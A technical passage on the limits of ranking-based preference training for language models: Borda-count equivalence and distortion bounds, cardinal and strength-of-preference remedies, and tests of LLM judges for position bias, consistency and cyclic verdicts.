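Standard preference training then works like a voting rule called the Borda count. On each query, an ability gets one point for every rival it beats, and the ability with the most points wins. Zhao and colleagues take this equivalence from earlier research, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) also uses it for when no penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

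The reason lies in how the Bradley-Terry model fits its rewards. If the data contain every pair of abilities equally often, the loss is lowest when each ability $i$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of queries on which ability $i$ beats ability $j$. The right-hand side is the ability's Borda points divided by the number of queries. The left-hand side is larger for abilities with higher rewards, so the ability with the most points gets the highest reward.

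Zhao and colleagues illustrate the danger with three queries and three abilities. These scores fit their example:

| Ability | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Z has the highest total, but the Borda count picks X. Z isn't the best ability for any query. In an election, it would be a compromise candidate whom every voter finds acceptable.

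### How large the loss can be

Social choice theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion, the best achievable average score divided by the average score achieved. Choosing A in the first version of the ten-query example gives a distortion of 9.5/9.0, or about 1.06.

Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method that sees only rankings, there is some goal for which the distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of abilities. This holds even with unlimited, error-free rankings collected during training. The result requires that queries far outnumber both abilities and categories.

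A simplified version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a model has 100 abilities and can't tell any queries apart, and the queries are divided into ten equal groups. In each group, a different ability ranks first and the other 99 follow in a fixed order. Whatever the training method does with these rankings, the trained model must use at least one of the ten top-ranked abilities no more than a tenth of the time.

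Suppose the group with that favourite turns out to be the only one that matters. Its favourite ability scores 1 on its queries and the others score almost nothing, while on all other queries every ability scores about 0.01. These scores are consistent with all the rankings. The trained model averages at most about

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$$

A model that always used the neglected ability would average 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 abilities and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51.

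### Learning from inconsistent verdicts

Real judges make mistakes, and under the Bradley-Terry model they make fewer when the gap between two answers is larger. This can correct the result in the ten-query example. If the scores in the table are the judge's rewards, the better answer wins 51.2% of the time when the gap is 0.05 and 72.1% when it is 0.95. A then wins 48.9% of all comparisons in the first case and 51.0% in the second. The pooled comparisons favour the right strategy in both cases, so the inconsistent judge provides better training data than the perfect one.

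Training can pick the wrong strategy again if the judge is more accurate. Suppose the judge gives every gap ten times as much weight. A then wins 62.2% of the comparisons on the nine ordinary queries and almost none on the tenth. Its overall share in the first case rises to 56.0%, so training picks A, the wrong strategy. In principle, a developer could still measure the large gap by repeating the comparison on the tenth query, but this would take many repeats because the judge would pick the worse answer only about once in 13,000 attempts. *Distortion of AI Alignment* reaches a related conclusion about users with different tastes. Even if every user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons don't contain enough information to maximise the users' average satisfaction.

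Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise is a dependable measure of importance. A developer would need to know exactly how a judge's error rate depends on the size of the gap, and can rarely check this. They also prove a second theorem for a judge whose choices depend on the ratio of two scores $u_A$ and $u_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{u_A}{u_A + u_B}$$

If the two answers to one query are worth 1 and 0.1, and the two answers to another are worth 0.001 and 0.0001, this judge prefers the better answer in 91% of cases on both. Its choices therefore don't show that the first query matters a thousand times as much. The distortion can then grow in proportion to the number of abilities, which is faster than the square root of that number. The growth is faster because the second theorem lets some queries be worth far more than others, not because the judge is noisy. The first theorem holds even when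 the abilities' scores on every query add up to one.

### Why backtracking may suffer

Zhao and colleagues expect preference training to be especially bad for cautious habits such as backtracking, in which a model checks or revises an earlier step of its reasoning. Backtracking fixes an answer if the earlier step was wrong, but otherwise it only makes the answer longer. Like strategy B, it can lose slightly on most queries and win by a lot on a few.

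A model that could recognise its mistakes could backtrack only after making one. Zhao and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with verifiers, on ten problems and found that the vast majority of its backtracking corrected no error. They conclude that it had learned to backtrack as a general habit. This evidence is rough, because a model did most of the classifying of the backtracking and people checked it only lightly.

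They then tested whether a judge would penalise the habit. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model not specially trained for reasoning, produced several answers to each problem in a set from MATH and LiveBench, a broader benchmark. Where possible, they selected two correct answers to a problem, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro chose between the two, following either instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT's labellers or a brief request to pick the better answer.

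| Pair of correct answers | Instructions | Direct answer preferred, LiveBench | Direct answer preferred, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Standard | 52% | 78% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Brief | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest direct, shortest backtracking | Standard | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest direct, shortest backtracking | Brief | 70% | 78% |

The judge preferred the direct answer in every row, including those that used the shortest backtracking answers, so the length of the longest ones can't be the whole explanation. However, the samples seem small. The published percentages are consistent with 27 pairs from LiveBench and either 18 or 36 from MATH, so the narrower majorities could easily be due to chance.

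The test also used only pairs in which both answers were correct, which excludes problems where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one. A judge that could check the result would presumably prefer backtracking on those problems. The experiment therefore measures how much backtracking counts against an answer when it wasn't needed, but not whether preference training would suppress it overall. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a model on these preferences.

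A verifier doesn't penalise backtracking, because it gives a correct answer the same reward with or without it. If backtracking corrects enough wrong answers, training with a verifier will favour it. A developer could also tell judges not to mark answers down for backtracking, but would need to know in advance that backtracking is useful.

### How far the theorem reaches

The square-root result is a worst case. In the proof, the scores are set after the method has selected a strategy, so that the neglected ability matters most. Real tasks are not usually designed to make the training method fail. If the gaps between answers are of similar size on every query, the strategy that wins most comparisons will generally also have the highest total score. Even in the ten-query example, choosing the wrong strategy loses only about 5% of the achievable score.

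It is also a simplification to say that a model routes queries to fixed abilities. Zhao and colleagues support the view that abilities are fixed by citing experiments in which models improved after training on a single problem, or on examples with faulty reasoning, which suggests that the abilities were already there. They also say that whether post-training can create new abilities is actively debated. If it can, a new ability might combine A's polish with B's reliability, which would remove the trade-off.

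A more practical escape is for the model to tell the queries apart. If it recognises the tenth query, it can use A for the other nine and B for that one, for a total of 9.95. Rankings are enough to teach it this. The full form of the theorem reflects the point. Ignoring constant factors, the guaranteed distortion is

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m},\ \frac{n}{\sqrt{n(\log F + c)} + c}\right\}$$

for $n$ queries, $m$ abilities, $c$ categories and $F$ possible ways of sorting queries into categories. With a million queries, 10,000 abilities and only a few categories, the first term can apply, and it equals 100. With 10,000 categories, the second term is at most about 9, and with 100,000 it is at most 2.4. A smaller guarantee doesn't prove that the actual loss is small, but it removes the reason to expect a huge one.

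This may be why preference training has worked well for tone and for refusing dangerous requests. A model can usually tell from the query whether the user wants a poem or instructions for building a bomb, but it has a much harder time predicting which algebra problems it will make a mistake on.

Allowing ties can also help. If the judge calls 1.0 and 0.95 a tie, B wins the only decisive comparison in the first case, and training correctly favours it. In the second case, all ten comparisons are ties, so A can't be identified as better from the rankings, but B is only slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues think this works only for tasks where a coarse distinction, such as success or failure, is good enough.

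### Asking how much better

Their main remedy is to add some cardinal information. In the ten-query example, it would be enough to ask how good A's answer to the tenth query is. They cite a voting rule that keeps the distortion below a fixed constant with relatively few such questions. The number needed grows in proportion to the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Meaningful numerical scores are hard to get. Developers collect rankings partly because people order things more reliably than they score them, as Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) note in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*.

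Whitfill and Slocum use money as the scale. Five labellers compared more than 25,000 pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. This took only about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The reward model then minimises

$$(r_w - r_l - \text{amount})^2$$

If we treat the gaps in the ten-query example as amounts of money, and the model has to learn one reward gap for all ten queries, this loss is lowest at the average gap, so one large gap can outweigh nine small ones. A's lead is then −0.05 in the first case and +0.04 in the second, and training picks the right strategy both times.

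Whitfill and Slocum tested this by comparing models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO that used how strongly labellers preferred one response to another favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials, so rankings alone were usually enough, but using the strength of preferences helped in those 48.

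The results from training a full chatbot are less convincing. On held-out pairs, the two methods identified the preferred answer 51.6% and 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Using the amounts raised accuracy from 44.8% to 47.2% on pairs that differed in substance and lowered it from 66.7% to 55.6% on pairs that differed in style. The win rate against GPT-4's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. The theory predicts the shift from style to substance, but both models were weak. The labellers also never had to pay the amounts they named, which made it easier for them to name arbitrary ones.

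### Ranking the strength of preferences

Another approach is to ask which of two preferences is stronger, without asking for a number. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use these judgements in DPO. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the paper's loss pushes A's lead over B to exceed C's current lead over D.

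This recovers some of the missing information. In the first version of the ten-query example, a judge would say that B's win on the tenth query is stronger than any of A's wins. But the judge would say the same if A's tenth answer scored 0.6, which would make A the better strategy by 9.6 to 9.5. Knowing that one gap is larger than each of nine others doesn't show whether it is larger than all nine combined. Comparisons with many intermediate gaps could narrow down how much larger it is.

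Chittepu and colleagues report improvements over ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by language models. In their main experiments, they derived the strength verdicts from those scores, so the results show that accurate verdicts are useful but not that people can supply them. They also found that giving stronger preferences more weight made the model write better answers, but made it worse at picking the winner in test pairs than giving every preference equal weight. Test accuracy counts a trivial comparison as much as an important one, so it can improve while the answers get worse.

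A developer can also infer strength from how people behave. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use response times, on the assumption that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are simply faster than others, so the method only compares times within a group, such as one annotator's verdicts. It sorts the $k$ comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to make that order probable:

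$$P(\text{order}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{l=j}^{k} e^{s_l}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's in the comparison ranked $j$. The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero. This comparison is always ranked last, which pushes every winner's reward above the loser's. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

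Kaufmann and colleagues test whether a reward model has learned the sizes of preferences by correlating the true and predicted gaps in value across many pairs of items, ignoring the direction of each gap. A correlation of 1 means the model has learned the relative sizes perfectly, and 0 means it has learned nothing about them. On synthetic tasks, their method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. However, the response times in these tasks were simulated to depend on the size of the gap. A real annotator may spot a spelling mistake in a second but need a minute to find a dangerous dose in a medical answer. Speed would then measure how easy the difference is to see rather than how much it matters.

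### What strength labels measure

The simplest method is to ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset records this strength on a scale from 1 to 3. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, audited these labels by setting aside one annotator's verdict on a pair and averaging the strengths the others had given. They then checked whether that annotator had preferred the same answer.

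The missing annotator agreed with the other annotators 96.35% of the time when they had stated weak preferences and 100% of the time when they had stated strong ones, a difference of only 3.65 points (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32). The audit included only cases in which all the other annotators preferred the same answer, so agreement was bound to be high, leaving little room for a larger difference. All of the roughly 118 disagreements among 7,165 verdicts were in the weak group, which suggests that the weak and strong labels carry information.

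But this shows how predictable a verdict is, which need not match how much it matters. The audit also can't show that a preference of strength 3 is three times as large as one of strength 1, which a developer would need to know to add up gains and losses across queries.

Khorasani and colleagues also trained models with the labels. One version of DPO requires the winner to lead by a margin that depends on the stated strength $k$:

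$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - \tau k)$$

$\Delta$ is the winner's lead under the current policy, and $\tau$ sets the size of the margin. The margin can't solve the ten-query problem, however strongly the judge prefers B on the tenth query. When the policy has no initial preference, each comparison pushes it by between 0.5 and 1, so A's nine wins push it toward A by at least 4.5 in total, while B's one win pushes it toward B by at most 1. The squared loss that Whitfill and Slocum use doesn't cap the push from a single comparison.

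In a test with 800 prompts, the margins alone gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a win rate of 54.8% against ordinary DPO (95% interval 51.4% to 58.2%), as scored by a separate reward model. A smaller Llama model had a win rate of 50.6%, indistinguishable from no effect. Khorasani and colleagues' full method reached 65.3% with the larger model, but it also adjusts for answer length and learns how strictly to enforce the margins on each prompt. Most of the full method's improvement therefore came from changes other than the strength labels.

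## Testing whether the judgements form an order

Before training a policy, a developer can have it write several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and ask the judge to compare them. These comparisons cost little compared with a training run, and they can show whether the judge's verdicts form an order even if nobody knows the correct order. The developer can ask the same question twice, swap the order in which two answers appear, ask a second judge, or look for cycles.

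### Asking again and swapping the answers

Repeating a comparison is a demanding test for people, who often change their verdicts after a few days. It can be almost no test for a language model, because a model set to choose the most probable word at every step will nearly always repeat its verdict, even if the verdict has no good basis. Changing something that shouldn't matter is more informative, and the simplest such change is to swap which answer comes first.

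*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) ran this test on six language models. The models compared 200 school texts in pairs, judging which text students would find easier. Each model compared every pair twice, once in each order, and the pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed. Teachers had already compared the same texts, and their judgements provided a human ranking to check against. The table shows how often each model picked the same text both times, for all pairs, for the quarter of pairs closest together in the teachers' ranking, and for the quarter furthest apart.

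| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

When each pair was shown in both orders, Gemma-3-4B picked the same text both times on only 22% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. On the rest, it chose whichever text came first. Its final ranking was still almost as good as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Counting the inconsistent verdicts as ties cancelled out Gemma's preference for the first text, and the remaining verdicts were enough to sort the texts roughly.

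Brocai and Becker repeated the experiment with 200 student essays. Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on all pairs correlated at 0.56 with the accuracy of the ranking, which could be chance in so small a sample. Consistency on the quarter of pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90. They explain this with the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts that flips are frequent between texts of nearly equal quality and rare between texts far apart, so only a flip on a distant pair is strong evidence of a mistake.

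A developer still can't ignore flips on close pairs. A text in a set of 200 can take part in 199 comparisons, so its random errors largely average out. An answer in a training group of eight takes part in only seven, so its errors average out less. The policy also writes all eight answers, so many of the pairs will be close.

Swapping the order of the answers can be part of the training method as well as a test. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains one model both to write answers and to judge them. The model compares each pair several times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. If it always picks whichever answer comes first, the two halves cancel and the pair counts as a draw.

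### Changing the judge

A verdict can stay the same under repetition and swapping and still depend on which judge gave it. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in a system that writes research reports. Two language models each ranked three reports for each of 45 open-ended tasks. One was Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training, and the other was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

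The two judges gave the same order on 28 of the 45 tasks. They disagreed about one pair on 12 tasks and two pairs on 5, and never gave opposite orders. If their rankings had been unrelated, only seven or eight tasks would have matched exactly, and about as many would have had opposite orders. The judges agreed on 113 of the 135 pairs, or 84%. Xie and colleagues inspected the disagreements and found that most were between reports with similar scores.

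Both judges used the same rubric, weights and reference report, which may account for some of their agreement. Two judges asked only which report is better might agree less. The test also can't detect a bias that both models share.

With more than two judges, a developer can use Kendall's W, which measures how far several complete rankings agree. If $m$ judges each rank $n$ answers, the developer adds up the ranks each answer received. When the judges agree, the best answer has a very low total and the worst a very high one. When they don't, the totals are similar. W measures the spread of the totals on a scale from 0 to 1:

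$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each answer's total and the average total.

In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) used Kendall's W to check whether four people with experience in data science agreed about the quality of short reports, each consisting of a chart and an interpretation of it. W ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 across six sets of five reports. Four people ranking at random would average 0.25 and would reach 0.55 about one time in twenty. Two of the six sets fell below 0.55. A W of 0.51 means that the average correlation between two annotators' rankings was 0.35, and a W of 0.65 corresponds to 0.53.

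A low W doesn't show that the individual judges lack an order. Suppose three people rank the three living rooms, one by comfort, one by cost and one by light, and each room gets one first, one second and one third place. Each room's ranks add up to 6, so W is 0, although each person has a firm ranking. A high W doesn't rule out cycles in a judge's preferences either, because a complete ranking can't contain a cycle.

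### Counting cycles

To find a judge's cycles, a developer has to ask for the comparisons one pair at a time. In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed how to count the cycles from the number of comparisons each answer won, without examining every set of three answers. Among any three answers, either one beats both of the others or the verdicts form a cycle. An answer with $s$ wins beats both others in $s(s-1)/2$ triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the cyclic ones:

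$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

Suppose a judge compares every pair of five answers, and the answers win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Five answers contain 10 triples. In a triple without a cycle, one answer beats the other two. The five answers do this in 3, 3, 1, 0 and 0 triples respectively, so 7 triples have no cycle and the other 3 are cyclic. Five answers can produce at most 5 cyclic triples. A judge choosing at random would produce 2.5 on average, because the three comparisons in a triple can turn out in eight equally likely ways, and two of those form a cycle.

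The judge in this example looks no better than a coin flip, but a single prompt proves very little. With five answers, coin flips produce three or more cycles on 53% of prompts and none on 11.7%. A coin-flipping judge would look perfectly consistent on 37.5% of prompts with four answers and on 75% of prompts with three.

A developer therefore has to pool the counts over many prompts. A hundred prompts with five answers each contain 1,000 triples. If the judge chose by coin flip, about 250 of them would be cyclic, and the count would almost always fall between 210 and 290, so a judge with 60 cycles is clearly not guessing. Treating each prompt as one observation is the safest way to calculate a margin of error, because triples from the same prompt share comparisons.

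Kendall and Babington Smith also turned the count into a coefficient of consistency by dividing it by its maximum:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

In the example, $\zeta$ is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. The coefficient is hard to compare between groups of different sizes, since a coin-flipping judge averages 0.5 with five answers but only 0.09 with thirty. The share of cyclic triples averages 25% for coin flips at any group size.

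Win counts can look orderly even when the comparisons behind them contain many cycles. Ou and colleagues illustrate their method with four answers that win 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. The formula shows that two of the four triples are cyclic, which is the maximum for four answers. GRPO would still turn these wins into advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, as if the judge had clearly separated two good answers from two bad ones.

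### Few cycles and unstable rankings

A judge's comparisons can be free of cycles and still produce a different ranking every time. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that picks a random order each time and answers every comparison in line with it. The paper also describes the opposite case, a method that always outputs the same ranking even though the comparisons it reports contain cycles.

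Three small open models compared people by the urgency of their needs, in a test of whether the judge with the most consistent judgements also gives the most stable rankings. Three datasets covered households needing housing support, and a fourth covered emergency-room patients. A Llama model had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four. A Qwen model had the lowest on three of them, yet its final rankings changed least between runs on all four. A developer who checked only consistency would therefore have chosen a different judge from one who checked only stability.

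The amount of data affects the stability of the ranking much more than it affects the share of cycles. In a simulation with 30 items, Pokharel and colleagues varied how many of the 435 pairs the judge compared. The estimated consistency stayed the same on average, but the correlation between the rankings from two runs rose from about 0.55, when each run used a random fifth of the pairs, to 1, when both used all of them. If a judge has few cycles but unstable rankings, more comparisons may be enough to stabilise them.

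The simulation also shows that a developer can estimate the cycle rate without comparing every pair. If the compared pairs are a random sample, the share of cycles among triples whose three pairs were all compared is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples. But these complete triples quickly become scarce as fewer pairs are compared. With 40% of pairs compared, only about 6% of triples are complete.

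Pokharel and colleagues report that the share of cycles in the real data stayed roughly constant as they added more people, whereas a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced items predicts a sharp fall. This contrast is probably weak evidence about the judges, because the researchers drew random subsets of the same people. A random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the whole set, so the expected share should not change.

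### Cycles in current judges

Brocai and Becker found strict cycles in 0.0% of triples for each of their six judges on both datasets. Almost all the inconsistencies involved ties.

| Kind of inconsistency | Example | Coin flips | The six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cycle | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Cycle with one tie | A beats B, B beats C, A ties with C | 18.8% | 0.0% to 4.9% |
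| Two ties and a winner | A ties with B, B ties with C, A beats C | 37.5% | 3.6% to 29.3% |

The column for coin flips follows from the design. A verdict that changes after the swap counts as a tie, so a coin-flipping judge would tie on half of all pairs, and its rate of strict cycles would drop from 25% to 3.1%. The 0.0% is still much better than guessing, but the swap makes it less impressive.

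When three items are compared in pairs, it can be reasonable to judge two of the pairs tied and still pick a winner in the third. Someone comparing three shades of paint may be unable to tell the first from the second or the second from the third, and still see that the first is lighter than the third. *TrustJudge* (2025) also traces most violations of transitivity to ties, and finds that a model's scores and comparisons can contradict each other, as people's did in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

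These low rates may not carry over to other tasks. Brocai and Becker used educational texts that differed a good deal in quality. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites research in which smaller models and more complex or subjective tasks were associated with more intransitive verdicts. A developer therefore has to do the count on the prompts and answers that the judge will evaluate in training.

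### Measuring how badly the verdicts fit an order

A cycle count treats every verdict as equally strong. HodgeRank, a method by Jiang and colleagues, also uses the size of each preference, which might come from strength labels or from how often one answer wins when the judge repeats a comparison.

Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by 2. The verdicts form an order, but the margins don't add up, because A should beat C by 5. HodgeRank finds the scores that best fit the margins, which here put A 2 points above B and B 1 point above C. This leaves 1 point on each comparison, running in a circle from A to B to C and back to A. The squares of the original margins sum to 17, of which the order accounts for 14 and the circle for 3.

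As Pokharel and colleagues describe it, the method splits the data into a part that fits a single ranking, a part made up of cycles among three answers, and a part made up of longer cycles. The last part matters when the judge has compared only some of the pairs. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but the judge has not compared A with C or B with D. No three answers have all been compared with each other, so the count of cyclic triples is zero even though the judgements form a cycle.

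*The Rankability of Data* (2019), by Anderson, Chartier and Langville, measures how far a set of verdicts is from a perfect order. According to *On the Graph Laplacian and the Rankability of Data* (2019), the measure combines the smallest number of verdicts that would have to be added or deleted to reach a perfect order with the number of different orders that many changes could produce. Rankability in this sense is calculated from a finished set of comparisons, whatever the judge based them on.

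Repairing a cycle among A, B and C takes two changes, deleting one verdict and adding its opposite. This can be done in three ways, which give the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, each with a different winner. If the judge says that A beats both B and C but gives no verdict between B and C, adding the missing verdict is enough. Two orders are then possible, and A comes first in both. The possible orders therefore show whether the verdicts at least settle which answer is best.

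Later work refines the measure. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) calculates the share of the data that agrees with the best-fitting order, which is two-thirds when three items form a cycle. It also measures how much the orders that tie for best fit can differ. *Developing a Ranking Problem Library (RPLIB) from a data-oriented perspective* (2022) also measures where in the ranking the undecided places are. This could be useful in training, since being unsure which of eight answers comes fourth does less harm than being unsure which comes first.

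*Rankability and Linear Ordering Problem* (2022) follows Anderson and colleagues' principle that a test of rankability should not depend on the algorithm that produces the ranking. This matters because a Bradley-Terry fit, a count of wins and a tournament may each produce a different order from the same inconsistent judgements, without revealing the inconsistency.

### Cycles in spatial judgements

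*When Spatial Reasoning Goes in Circles* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, counts cycles in answers to spatial questions. The researchers used Blender to render scenes of up to 20 objects placed at random in a cube ten metres wide. They asked five models about every pair of objects, one pair at a time. The question was which object was further left, which was higher, or which was further away. Each combination of direction and number of objects had 150 scenes.

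Depth was the hardest direction, since a flat image shows it only indirectly. The table gives the results for depth.

| Model | Comparisons correct | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.8% | 5.2% |
| InternVL2-40B | 60.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 54.9% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 43.7% | 18.4% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |

True depths never form a cycle, so at least one of the three answers in a cycle must be wrong. The submission is therefore incorrect when it states that the three answers might each be correct on their own.

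It also offers a formula for how often cycles should occur. Suppose a model perceives the difference in depth between two objects with random noise, and the noise is independent for each question. Take three objects in order of depth. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the chances of a correct answer for the two neighbouring pairs, and $\gamma$ the chance for the outer pair. Then

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \alpha\beta(1-\gamma) + (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)\gamma$$

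The first term is the chance that the model gets both neighbouring pairs right and the outer pair wrong, and the second is the chance of the reverse. The researchers estimate the noise for GPT-4o at 0.71 metres. If neighbouring objects are half a metre apart, the model should be right on 76% of neighbouring pairs and 92% of outer pairs, and the formula gives a cycle 9.9% of the time. If they are a metre apart, the cycle rate falls to 0.8%. In separate tests with three objects, the observed rates were within 2.9 percentage points of the formula's predictions, although some cycles remained even at large distances.

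However, the noise model doesn't fit the accuracy figures. With noise of 0.71 metres among objects scattered through a ten-metre cube, GPT-4o would be right on about 95% of pairs, not 71%. No amount of noise can push accuracy below 50%, so LLaVA, at 43.7%, must have tended to reverse the order. The submission mentions biases that might contribute, such as judging objects to be closer when they are lower in the image or larger.

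There are other reasons for caution. All five models are from 2024. The submission reports the same rate for GPT-4o, 3.84%, for scenes with ten objects and scenes with twelve. It also claims that cycle rates predict performance on four spatial benchmarks, with rank correlations of −0.97 and −0.98. These correlations are based on only five models, and they should be −1, because the listed scores put the models in exactly the opposite order to their cycle rates. Almost any measure on which stronger models do better would produce a similar result. Finally, the models ordered objects in a scene, whereas a judge used in training has to order candidate answers about a scene, which may be easier or harder.

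### Consistency without accuracy

*When Spatial Reasoning Goes in Circles* asked each model to list all the objects from nearest to furthest, and then to answer the questions about pairs consistently with its list. This removed more than 95% of the cycles but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

They conclude that the models can work out a consistent order but don't apply it when they answer one question at a time. But the new instructions required consistency, so any model that followed them would stop producing cycles. If the lists had drawn on a better view of the scene, accuracy should have risen, but the models made about as many mistakes as before, even though their answers no longer contradicted each other.

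Most of GPT-4o's mistakes had little to do with cycles. Reversing fewer than 2% of its depth verdicts would have removed every cycle, yet 29% of the verdicts were wrong. The order that best fitted its verdicts was therefore wrong about more than a quarter of all pairs. A developer who checked only for cycles would have thought it a reliable judge of depth.

The same caution applies to any judge that ranks a whole group of answers at once, such as Niu and colleagues' model, because a ranked list cannot contain cycles. To test whether such a judge has a settled order, a developer has to shuffle the answers and ask for the list again, or ask about some of the pairs separately.

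Training can also impose consistency. In Ou and colleagues' method, the model earns a reward as a judge whenever its verdict on a pair agrees with the ranking implied by all its verdicts on the group. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would earn the full reward. They guard against this by counting only pairs whose lengths differ by less than about 20% and giving shorter winners more credit. A judge that always preferred the more confident answer would still earn the full reward despite this safeguard.

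Training a model to avoid cycles may improve its accuracy. The spatial study trained LLaVA on questions about its scenes, with and without a penalty for cycles. The penalty lowered the cycle rate from 6.8% to 4.1% and raised accuracy from 61.2% to 63.4%. But this training also included correct answers, so the model wasn't learning from consistency alone.

### Failures the tests can detect

The next table shows how some simple judges would do if a developer asked them about one pair at a time and showed the answers in random order. The two judges of rooms compare the same three living rooms as before.

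| Judge | Same verdict when asked again | Same verdict after a swap | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the truly better answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always prefers the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Invents a new random list each time and follows it | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each pair | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer shown | 100% | 0% | 25% |
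| Picks the room that wins on two of three criteria | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judges rooms by one criterion, chosen at random each time | 56% | 56% | 33% |

No single test exposes all the faulty judges. The judge that picks the first answer passes the repetition test, the one with random lists produces no cycles, and the one that counts criteria fails only the test for cycles. Together, the tests detect guessing, position bias and cycles. They therefore catch failures of the first condition for a rankable task, a settled order, and some failures of the second, since a judge who can't see the relevant quality may guess.

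The tests don't show why a judge fails. It may flip its verdicts because it has no preference, because it can't see the difference, or because the answers are equally good. A developer can narrow this down by adding pairs in which one answer is obviously better, for example by deleting half of the other answer. If a judge is consistent on those pairs but flips on the policy's own answers, those answers may be too similar, and the judge should be allowed to call a tie.

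The judge that prefers longer answers gets the same results as the perfect one. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a perfectly consistent bias. The tests also can't show whether order alone is enough for the goal, since the verdicts in the ten-query example would pass them all.

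## Testing whether the order will improve the model

A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes every test of consistency, so a developer also needs to test the judge on pairs where the better answer is known. Even an accurate judge may provide little useful feedback if the policy's answers rarely differ in the quality that matters. The simplest check is to count the pairs that differ in that quality.

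### Counting the informative pairs

Suppose a policy solves a mathematics problem in 10% of its attempts. Two attempts form an informative pair if exactly one is correct, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Of 100 pairs, on average 18 are informative, 81 contain two wrong answers and 1 contains two correct ones. If the judge picks the correct answer in 70% of the informative pairs, it gives 12.6 right verdicts and 5.4 wrong ones. Unless the judge can call a tie, it must decide the other 82 pairs on something other than correctness.

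The right verdicts outnumber the wrong ones by 7.2. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct and the judge has accuracy $a$ on informative pairs, this lead per 100 pairs is

$$100 \times 2p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

| Correct answers | Informative pairs in 100 | Judge's accuracy on them | Right minus wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9 | 70% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 18 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 18 | 70% | 7.2 |
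| 50% | 50 | 70% | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 85% | 35 |

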